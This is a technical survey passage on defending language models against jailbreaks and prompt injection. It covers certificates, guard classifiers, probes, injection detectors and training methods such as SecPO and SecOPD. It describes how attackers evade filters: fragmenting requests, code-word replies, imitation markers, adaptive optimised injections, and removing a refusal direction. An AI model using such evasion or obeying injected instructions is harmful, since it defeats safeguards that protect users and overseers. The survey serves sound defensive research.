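To prove robustness to even three changed tokens, a defender would have to accept a large loss of accuracy. The team also tested actual attacks, and GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% of the tokens visible. The error in the theorem doesn't affect that result, which is evidence only about the attacks they ran.

Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on versions of the prompt with different tokens erased, without using random noise. If the attacker only added tokens, and the system erases enough combinations, one version is the original request, so the filter only has to recognise the request in its plain form. Robey and colleagues object that the computation required grows with the length of the prompt.

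### Certificates for edited text and altered images

Cheng and colleagues' proof compares texts of the same length, but real attackers also insert and delete words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given number of edits. Its noise only deletes tokens, which is enough because two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their tokens in the same order, and random deletion often reduces both to the same shorter text.

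Earlier methods deleted the same share of tokens from every input, although long texts can usually lose more than short ones before a classifier gets them wrong. AdaptDel makes the deletion rate depend on length. This complicates the proof, which has to compare two noise distributions because an attacker who inserts words also changes the rate. At the same certified accuracy, the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. The number of texts grows very quickly with each edit, so for a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about five more substitutions.

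AdaptDel protects a classifier's label, so a developer could use it in a filter that screens prompts, but it gives no guarantee about the text a language model writes.

Seferis and colleagues work with vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. They add Gaussian noise to the picture, leave the text unchanged, and have a judge label each reply. Since pictures are continuous, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly, and the certificate covers every picture within the radius, including adaptively chosen ones. It doesn't cover any change to the text. They also show that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual reduces the radius only a little, which matters because each sample requires generating a whole reply.

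Their treatment of the judge's mistakes is less convincing. If the judge labels a share q of the replies harmless and mislabels either kind of reply with probability ε, the true harmless share is

$$p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender can safely ignore the judge's errors, because p is at least as large as q whenever q is above one half. This holds only if the judge is equally likely to mislabel a harmful reply and a harmless one. Suppose instead that it labels 20% of harmful replies harmless and never flags a harmless one. If it labels 55% of all replies harmless, only about 44% are, and most are harmful.

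### Why each token can't have its own certificate

All of these methods certify a single label. Certifying each next token as a separate classification does not certify the whole reply, because each token's certificate holds only if the tokens before it stay the same.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, developed a sound method for attacks that alter a model's fine-tuning data rather than the user's prompt. Suppose an agent writes "Pay Anna 20 euros", and separate certificates show that an attacker would need to alter at least 3 training records to change "Pay" and at least 10 to change "20". An attacker who can alter 3 records may be able to turn "Pay" into "Send". The amount would then no longer be protected, because the certificate for "20" applies only when the sentence begins with "Pay Anna".

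The sound rule is to use the smallest number certified for any token in the reply, here 3. If an attack changes the reply, some token must be the first to change. The tokens before it are unchanged, so that token's certificate applies.

Ghitu and Wicker define two properties that a certificate for generated text could protect. A reply is stable up to k altered records if no such alteration changes any of its tokens. It is valid up to k altered records if no such alteration makes the model produce an output from a specified harmful set. Writing D for the original data, D′ for any version that differs in at most k records, and H for the harmful set, the two requirements for a prompt x are

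$$\text{stability: } f_{D'}(x)=f_D(x)\qquad\qquad \text{validity: } f_{D'}(x)\notin H$$

Stability is often stricter than necessary. Cleaning advice that begins with "To" instead of "You" is no longer stable but may be just as good. Differential privacy is a looser kind of stability guarantee, which limits how much one record can change the distribution of trained models. Validity is closer to what a developer wants, and is lost if, for example, the advice now recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. But someone has to specify H, and because the method rules out particular phrases, an attacker could elicit the same advice in other words.

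### Voting over separate parts of the training data

To obtain these certificates, Ghitu and Wicker build on an older method for classifiers. The developer divides the fine-tuning data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on the next token. An altered record can affect only the model trained on its shard. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the leader has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result is certain to survive k altered records when

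$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

Suppose 50 models vote, with 34 for one token, 10 for another and 6 scattered. The lead is 24, so k can be as high as 11. Eleven switched votes would leave the score at 23 to 21, and a twelfth would tie it. Similarly, when a model answers from retrieved documents, processing the passages separately and taking a vote can protect the answer.

To violate validity, the attacker has to make one particular harmful token win. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many records the attacker must alter to do this. The attacker alters the fewest records by taking votes from the leader until it is tied with the second-placed token, then from both until they are tied with the third, and so on, giving every vote to the target. In the example above, if the target starts with no votes, altering 16 records still leaves it behind by 18 to 16, so the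 certificate covers 16 records instead of 11.

### Certified tool calls and their cost

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a small language model (about a billion parameters) to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training records into 500 shards of 100 and treated every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 records, or 0.5% of the data, to change the system's call. This is close to the maximum for 500 voters, because 250 switched votes produce a tie even when all the models initially agree.

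A certified call can still be wrong. The ensemble picked the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, the time per answer rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors could bring it back to 0.3 seconds, with a corresponding increase in hardware cost. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 records.

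Longer text is much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on human preferences between pairs of replies, using 20 shards. In the abstract, they report certifying stability over eight tokens, which is the average against a single altered record under a more elaborate voting rule with a run-off between the leading tokens. Against nine altered records, the average was about one token. They could certify validity for longer, at 20 to 25 tokens against one altered record and 8 to 9 against nine.

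The models can also vote on whole phrases instead of single tokens. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computation, although the votes may be split among slightly different wordings. Later phrases had stronger certificates than early ones, partly because the models, each trained on little data, tended to end up giving the same stock refusals. A strong certificate can therefore result from a reply being generic and unhelpful.

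In practice, the vote was effective against attacks far larger than any the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase in the prompt would make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, this worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble. As with SmoothLLM, these rates were measured on one attack and don't guarantee protection against others.

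The certificates for training data also leave out many possible attacks. They cover only the fine-tuning records, so an attacker who had tampered with the original model would affect every model in the vote. They also assume that the prompt is not adversarial. A jailbreak prompt alters no training records, and it may cause most of the 500 models to comply.

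## Screening prompts and outputs with a separate classifier

A filter is a second program that reads the prompt, the reply or both and decides whether to let them through, without changing the language model. The filter only has to choose between two labels, so part of the generation problem becomes classification again. Developers can train a filter on adversarial inputs, smooth it, or certify its labels with a method like AdaptDel. Attackers can search for text that the filter mislabels, as Biggio and colleagues did with malware detectors.

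### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter needs no examples of attacks. It runs a language model over the prompt and computes the perplexity, which measures how surprising the T tokens are on average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 10 if every token has probability 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has probability 0.0001. A typical GCG suffix looks like random tokens and has a far higher perplexity than prose, so a simple cut-off can catch it.

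Fluent attacks pass a perplexity filter because it measures how likely the wording is, regardless of what the user requests. A jailbreak that a person wrote as a story is ordinary prose. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts, and any other search-based attack can add a perplexity penalty to its loss. Long prompts also dilute the signal from an unlikely string. If 20 tokens of probability 0.0001 follow 980 tokens of probability 0.1, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only from 10 to about 11.5. Scoring short windows fixes the dilution but causes more false alarms on code and rare languages. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, call such filters brittle to paraphrasing.

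### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that developers fine-tune to label text as harmful or harmless. It can judge meaning, but its accuracy depends on its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) generates that data from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies in every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. A pool of harmless text helps limit false alarms.

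The system has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the second classifier scores the text after every token and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. For a reply t₁, …, t_T with label y, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful, its training loss is

$$\lambda L_{\text{next token}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

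The first term of the loss keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. The second, a sum of binary cross-entropies, trains it to predict from each prefix of a reply whether the complete reply will be harmful. During training, the team gradually replaces each prediction with the highest one so far, because a single high score permanently ends the reply.

The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They had to find one attack that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic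 on Claude's website.

The second system, which screened only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The contest's participants never attacked this system, so no single system both went through the long human test and had the low refusal rate.

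Many of the best reports in the contest exploited the grading by using harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long replies that earned points through their length. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

### Reading the whole exchange

Separate classifiers for prompts and replies each process only half of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two ways around them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker can split a request into fragments, scatter them through a harmless document and have the model reassemble them, or can make the model answer in a code defined only in the prompt. For example, if the model calls each reagent a food flavouring, the reply looks harmless by itself.

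Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between these results worried the team because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. It uses 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so another classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic first and passes on about 10% of it. This first classifier can tolerate many false alarms because the traffic it flags gets a closer check instead of a refusal.

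A linear probe takes even less compute. It reuses the activations that the protected model already computes, joins those from all layers into one vector ψ_t for each token, and computes a score z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

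Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward, because the label describes the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and weight the loss at each position by

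$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. The probe can then call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a great deal.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores each escalated exchange. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

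In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
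| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system clearly needs much less computation than the first. If the first still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the last would add less than 1%. The evidence that the last system is more robust is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, no one found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

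Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement is much smaller when measured against their own rerun of the older design, which refused only 0.073%. The last system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

### Filters on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters of this kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a probe screens all traffic for cyberattacks, and a trained language model classifies what the probe flags. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal by default.

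This fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, so Anthropic set a very cautious threshold. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that many of these requests were very likely benign but fell within a deliberate safety margin, and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

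Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, uses the same two stages to screen for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this version describes a narrower rule that lets users look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs. The filter raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

### Detecting injected instructions

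A filter against prompt injection can ask whether a document contains an instruction or whether the model is going to obey it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train a separate probe for each. Both use attention weights, which show how much each part of the network (a "head") draws on each token. For every head, BASIS computes

$$\rho=\frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}}+\epsilon}$$

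where S_ins is the attention on the developer's instructions, S_data is the attention on the outside data, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on the instructions and 0.6 on the data gets a ρ of about 0.33. BASIS reads these values before the model starts its reply.

On the open model Qwen3-8B, the presence probe separated clean from injected text perfectly on all four tasks tested. But when the task was to judge the sentiment of a text, the model ignored 322 of 500 injections even with the weakest prompt. A filter that rejected every injected text would have blocked those 322 unnecessarily. BASIS rejects a text only if the second probe also predicts that the injection will work. On that task, it wrongly blocked at most 12.4% of the harmless injections, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got through and worked.

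The rule makes the filter easier to evade, because an attacker needs to get past only one of the two probes. In the strongest adaptive test, GCG optimised injections to work while keeping the second probe's score low. The share of attacks that succeeded despite the filter rose from 0.6% to 24.0%. The other three adaptive attacks failed, but each test used only 50 attack texts. A developer who expects capable attackers could reject on the first probe alone, but then anyone who plants an injection could make the system refuse a task it would have completed safely.

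MINE doesn't look for attacks at all. It cuts the retrieved text into short passages and keeps the ones most relevant to the user's question, on the assumption that an injected instruction is about something else. If e_q is the embedding of the question and e_C the normalised average embedding of the chosen passages, it maximises

$$-\tfrac12\log\big(1-(e_q\cdot e_C)^2\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

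The first term approximates the information that the passages and the question share. It is 0.51 for a similarity of 0.8 and 0.05 for a similarity of 0.3. The second term penalises passages that are far from the rest. On Llama-3.2-3B, static attacks succeeded in 12.0% of cases without this penalty and in 0.5% with it.

Phan and colleagues then gave the attacker the full algorithm and its settings. The attacker planted two injections that matched the document's topic, one near each end. With Llama-3.1-70B as the model, the injections succeeded in 4.76% of cases on short texts and 23.20% on texts of about 4,000 words. Accuracy also fell to 65% on the longer texts. These may be harder partly because MINE keeps 40 passages instead of five. One trained detector stopped every attack in this test, but it removed so much text that the model answered only 6% to 23% of questions correctly. Filtering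 by relevance also doesn't protect against corpus poisoning, because the planted document is deliberately on topic.

### Fooling the model and the filter together

These results match an earlier finding about image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten proposed detectors they examined. They wrote new loss functions to produce altered pictures that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Text attacks do the same when they add a detector's score to their objective, as Zhan and colleagues did with prompt injections.

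Defenders of filters usually reply that even a breakable filter is useful, because it stops unsophisticated attackers and slows the others. Tests of Fable 5's cyber filter support this. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again after a block, completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8 with its default filters. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. After about two more days, its attack sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably to the end. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested nearly identical safeguards on Opus 4.8 and spent five days adapting an older attack to exploit one browser flaw.

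Anthropic expects the filter to withstand several days of continuous attacks by top experts, and plans to update it when someone publishes a general jailbreak. The plan works only for a hosted model, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

### Base rates and the choice of threshold

A filter can be accurate and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of ordinary prompts. A million prompts contain 100 attacks, of which it flags 95, and 999,900 ordinary prompts, of which it flags about 5,000. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

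$$\frac{95}{95+5{,}000}\approx 1.9\%$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% raises the share of alarms that are correct to 16%. Adding a second check instead, one that confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, leaves about 90 attacks and 50 ordinary prompts, so 64% of the final alarms are correct. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is one reason to pair a probe with a separate classifier.

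To choose a threshold, start with the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that a prompt is an attack, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false and allowing it has an expected cost of pC_miss. Blocking is better when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. By this rule, a filter with the 1.9% share above is worth using to screen for content about nerve agents, but probably not for swear words.

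A filter's score is rarely a reliable probability, especially for attacks unlike those in its training data. Developers therefore usually set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on one set of ordinary conversations, with looser limits on two other sets. Developers should count false alarms per conversation, since a filter that checks every token has many chances to err. If each token independently had one chance in 100,000 of a false alarm, a 1,000-token reply would have about a 1% chance of at least one.

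The sample of ordinary traffic has to be large, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations contain only two or three false alarms. The sample should also include many conversations from the users the filter is most likely to block by mistake. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than in general traffic.

The share of attacks caught should be measured again at the chosen threshold, against an attacker who is trying to evade the filter. In the strongest test of BASIS, the second probe caught 73% of the working injections instead of 94%. A similar drop in the example above would let through 27 of every 100 attacks instead of 5, and the false-alarm rate would not reflect the change.

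## Training models to ignore instructions hidden in data

A filter doesn't make the language model itself less vulnerable, so developers can also train the model to use outside data without obeying the instructions in it. Adversarial training against jailbreaks rewards the model for refusing, but here it shouldn't refuse, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs the data to carry it out.

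### One sequence for instructions and data

When the hotel agent opens a web page, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and ends, and well-written software stops outside text from containing real ones. But the model processes every token with the same weights, so whether it treats the page as information or as a command depends on its training. Text that imitates the markers can be enough to confuse it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack using imitation markers hijacked the small model Qwen3-4B in 46% of cases.

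Image defences require that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. This requirement fits badly here because an agent is supposed to react to data. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user asks an agent to check the rating of some running shoes and buy another pair if it is below 4.0. The rating is 3.2, so the agent should buy another pair. With a one-digit change, to 4.2, it should do nothing. A paragraph of planted instructions is a much bigger change to the data, but it should not change what the agent does.

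A successful injection can look normal. Routine office notes have got past filters, and attackers have also used first-person accounts of work supposedly done, which contain no imperative verb. Chen and colleagues read the attacks that still worked on their best model and found that many presented the unauthorised action as a step needed for the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

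What does carry over from image classifiers is the idea of consistency. Write x_clean for the input without the injection, x_inj for the same input with it, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the trained one. Chen and colleagues want the trained model to behave as if the injection weren't there, and to behave like the original model on clean data. Together these give the target

$$p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=p_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

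The trainer can compute the right-hand side, having planted the injection and kept the clean version. Nobody has that version once the agent is in use, so the model has to learn the behaviour beforehand.

### Separate channels and preferred replies

StruQ, a method from 2025, gives outside data a message type of its own. The trainer plants instructions in the data with fixed templates and trains the model to reproduce a reply y that answers only the user's request, by minimising

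$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{inj}},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case. Training an agent to copy recorded replies can also make it less useful. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on attacks from two automated tools, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 62% to 49% with one tool's attacks and to 54% with the other's. This is probably because recorded replies give the model no feedback when its own actions differ from the recording.

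SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign add an example of what not to do. Each training case has a good reply y_w, which the original model wrote from the clean input, and a bad reply y_l, which it wrote when given the planted instruction as its task. The training loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right]\right)$$

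Here σ is the logistic function and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. On Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign barely changed the average score on six ordinary benchmarks (88.4%, compared with 88.9% before). It cut the success rate of static attacks on SEP, a collection of text tasks with planted instructions, from 98.9% to 2.9%. But an evolutionary search with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 93.7% of SEP cases. On AgentDojo, the same kind of search succeeded in 63 of 80 cases, compared with 65 for the model without Meta-SecAlign.

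Chen and colleagues trace part of this weakness to the p₀ terms in the loss. These terms make the loss measure progress from the original model's behaviour on the injected input, which is the behaviour training is meant to remove. Suppose an injection shifts the log-odds by 40 towards the bad reply, and training has so far undone 30 of that. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 3, and the example's weight in the next update is σ(−3), or about 0.05. The example now has little effect on training, although the log-odds are still 10 away from their value without the injection.

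SecPO replaces p₀(·|x_inj) with p₀(·|x_clean) in both fractions. In the same example the quantity inside σ becomes −1 and the weight rises to 0.73.

Meta-SecAlign is also weak partly because it trains only on simple templates. SecPO therefore adds adversarial training. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, a judge scores how well each works against the current weights, and the best one goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, the model trains on the strongest of 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of the evolutionary search on SEP fell from 89.1% with Meta-SecAlign to 29.2% after training on the stronger attacks, and to 12.3% after also adding the new loss.

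The team trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections it had found against the smaller Llama model. With the DPO loss, the search still succeeded in 60.9% of SEP cases, so training on attacks prepared in advance again gave limited protection by itself. With the SecPO loss, the search succeeded in 13.3%. On AgentDojo, it broke 7 of 80 cases instead of 63. The trained model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, one task more than before training.

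### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank instructions by their source. Developer instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank anything in a document or a tool's output. The model may still follow an instruction in the data if it agrees with a higher-ranking one. This approach is more flexible than ignoring all instructions in the data, but harder to specify.

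OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B with this hierarchy. In the PIPETTE tests, a tree-shaped search called TAP hijacked the model in 20 of 40 AgentDojo cases and an evolutionary search did so in 37, with about 250 attempts per case. The model completed about half of the ordinary tasks. The tests didn't include a version of the model trained without the hierarchy, so they don't show how much that training helped.

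In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried a reinforcement-learning method based on later work on the hierarchy. The model writes a reply, and a judge rewards it if it ignores the injection. They tested the method with PISmith, which trains a separate attacker model against each defence and gives it ten attempts per case. PISmith's success rate on SEP was 61.2% against this method, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. But the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 92.8% to 82.5%.

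### Scoring each token

A hijacked model often answers the user's question correctly and then adds a sentence the attacker wanted. A single reward for the whole reply doesn't show which words were wrong. SecOPD, published in August 2026, gives each token its own score.

The model being trained writes a reply z to the attacked input. The original model then processes the same reply, but with the clean input in front of it. The score for token t is

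$$A_t=\log p_0(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})-\log p_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\text{inj}},\,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the trained model gave the first word of the attacker's sentence a probability of 0.5, and the original model gives it 0.001, the score is −6.2. A word that answers the user gets about the same probability from both models and scores near zero. No judge is needed.

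PISmith succeeded in only 9.0% of SEP cases against SecOPD. On average across seven benchmarks, the trained model was as useful as before, although it completed slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks (90.7% instead of 92.8%). Peng and colleagues also examined 46 maths problems that only the original model had solved. The trained model's reasoning was wrong in just four, but in 20 it switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer.

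The 9.0% depended heavily on the attack. Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SecOPD's, ran their 800-attempt search on the same defence and succeeded in 86.7% of cases. SecOPD had trained on simple planted instructions. Training on the optimised injections from SecPO instead reduced the search's success rate to 34.4%.

The table compares the methods on Qwen3.6-27B. The attack columns give success rates on SEP. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed, with the untrained model's share under the same settings in brackets.

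| Training | PISmith, 10 attempts | Evolutionary search, 800 attempts | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 93.7% | 87.6% (89.7%) |
| Reward for the whole reply | 61.2% | – | 82.5% (92.8%) |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 86.7% | 93.8% (92.8%) |
| DPO with optimised injections | 6.5% | 60.9% | – |
| SecOPD with optimised injections | 0.4% | 34.4% | 92.8% (92.8%) |
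| SecPO with optimised injections | 1.8% | 13.3% | 90.7% (89.7%) |

Chen and colleagues measured SecOPD's ordinary AgentDojo score at 93.8%, three points higher than Peng and colleagues did, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

A model trained this way also reasons as if the injection weren't there. Peng and colleagues warn that this could weaken monitors that look for signs of an attack in the model's written reasoning.

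### Matching activations

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the methods above have to supervise all of them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, apply the consistency target before the model writes anything. If h[ℓ, t] is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, training minimises

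$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t]-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

The set T contains the last few tokens that the clean and attacked prompts share, usually about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. By that point the network has combined information from the whole prompt, so returning the activations to their clean values should remove much of the injection's influence. This doesn't guarantee the same reply as the clean prompt, because later tokens can still attend directly to the injected text.

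Shah and colleagues compared activation training with training the model to reproduce the original model's reply to the clean prompt, including its reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded in 29.6% of cases after activation training and 4.4% after reply training. An attacker model trained against each defence succeeded in 37.0% of cases after activation training and 57.4% after reply training. Activation training was more robust to adaptive attack on four of the five models, but on one of those, Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method gave much protection. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, reply training was more robust but made the model much worse at ordinary classification tasks. On the other four models, both methods roughly preserved accuracy, though activation training usually reduced it slightly more.

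All the injection tests used single exchanges, and the adaptive attacker only had to make the reply start with a chosen word. These tests don't show how the method would work in an agent that reads dozens of documents.

Shah and colleagues also trained models against jailbreaks this way and found that the protection was roughly one direction in activation space. Adding that direction to Qwen3-8B without this training made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, though at that strength it also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting the direction from the trained model made it comply with most of the jailbreaks, so anyone who can download such a model could probably remove the protection.

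### Reasoning from the user's task

A defence that looks for signs of an injection depends on text that the attacker can rewrite. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents RETA, a method that trains the model to reason from the user's request, which is outside the attacker's control. Before each action, the model identifies anything in the latest data intended to redirect it, then checks that every tool call it plans follows from the user's task.

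Training uses reinforcement learning on whole tasks, with separate rewards for not carrying out the injected task, for completing the user's task and for making the two checks. The reward for the checks has less weight, because a model that describes an injection correctly and then obeys it has still failed.

Six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against Qwen3-4B with RETA, compared with 12.5% with Meta-SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.75% and 5.00%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen3-4B and from 48.5% to 45.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign, so some of RETA's extra protection came with a loss of usefulness to the user.

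The average also makes RETA look a bit safer than it is, because several of the attacks were weak. They succeeded in only 32.1% of cases on average against the undefended Qwen3-4B, even though the team picked cases in which that model was already vulnerable. The best attack on the RETA-trained version succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%).

He and colleagues found that in some of the remaining failures, the model identified the injected task as untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use data that the user's task required.

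### When thousands of attacks repeat one technique

SecPO, RETA and many commercial developers use automated tools to find attacks for training. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more successful attacks produces a more robust model. They ran PISmith and a similar tool, RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

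The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies against three other attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The strongest attack succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 27.5% against the other copy.

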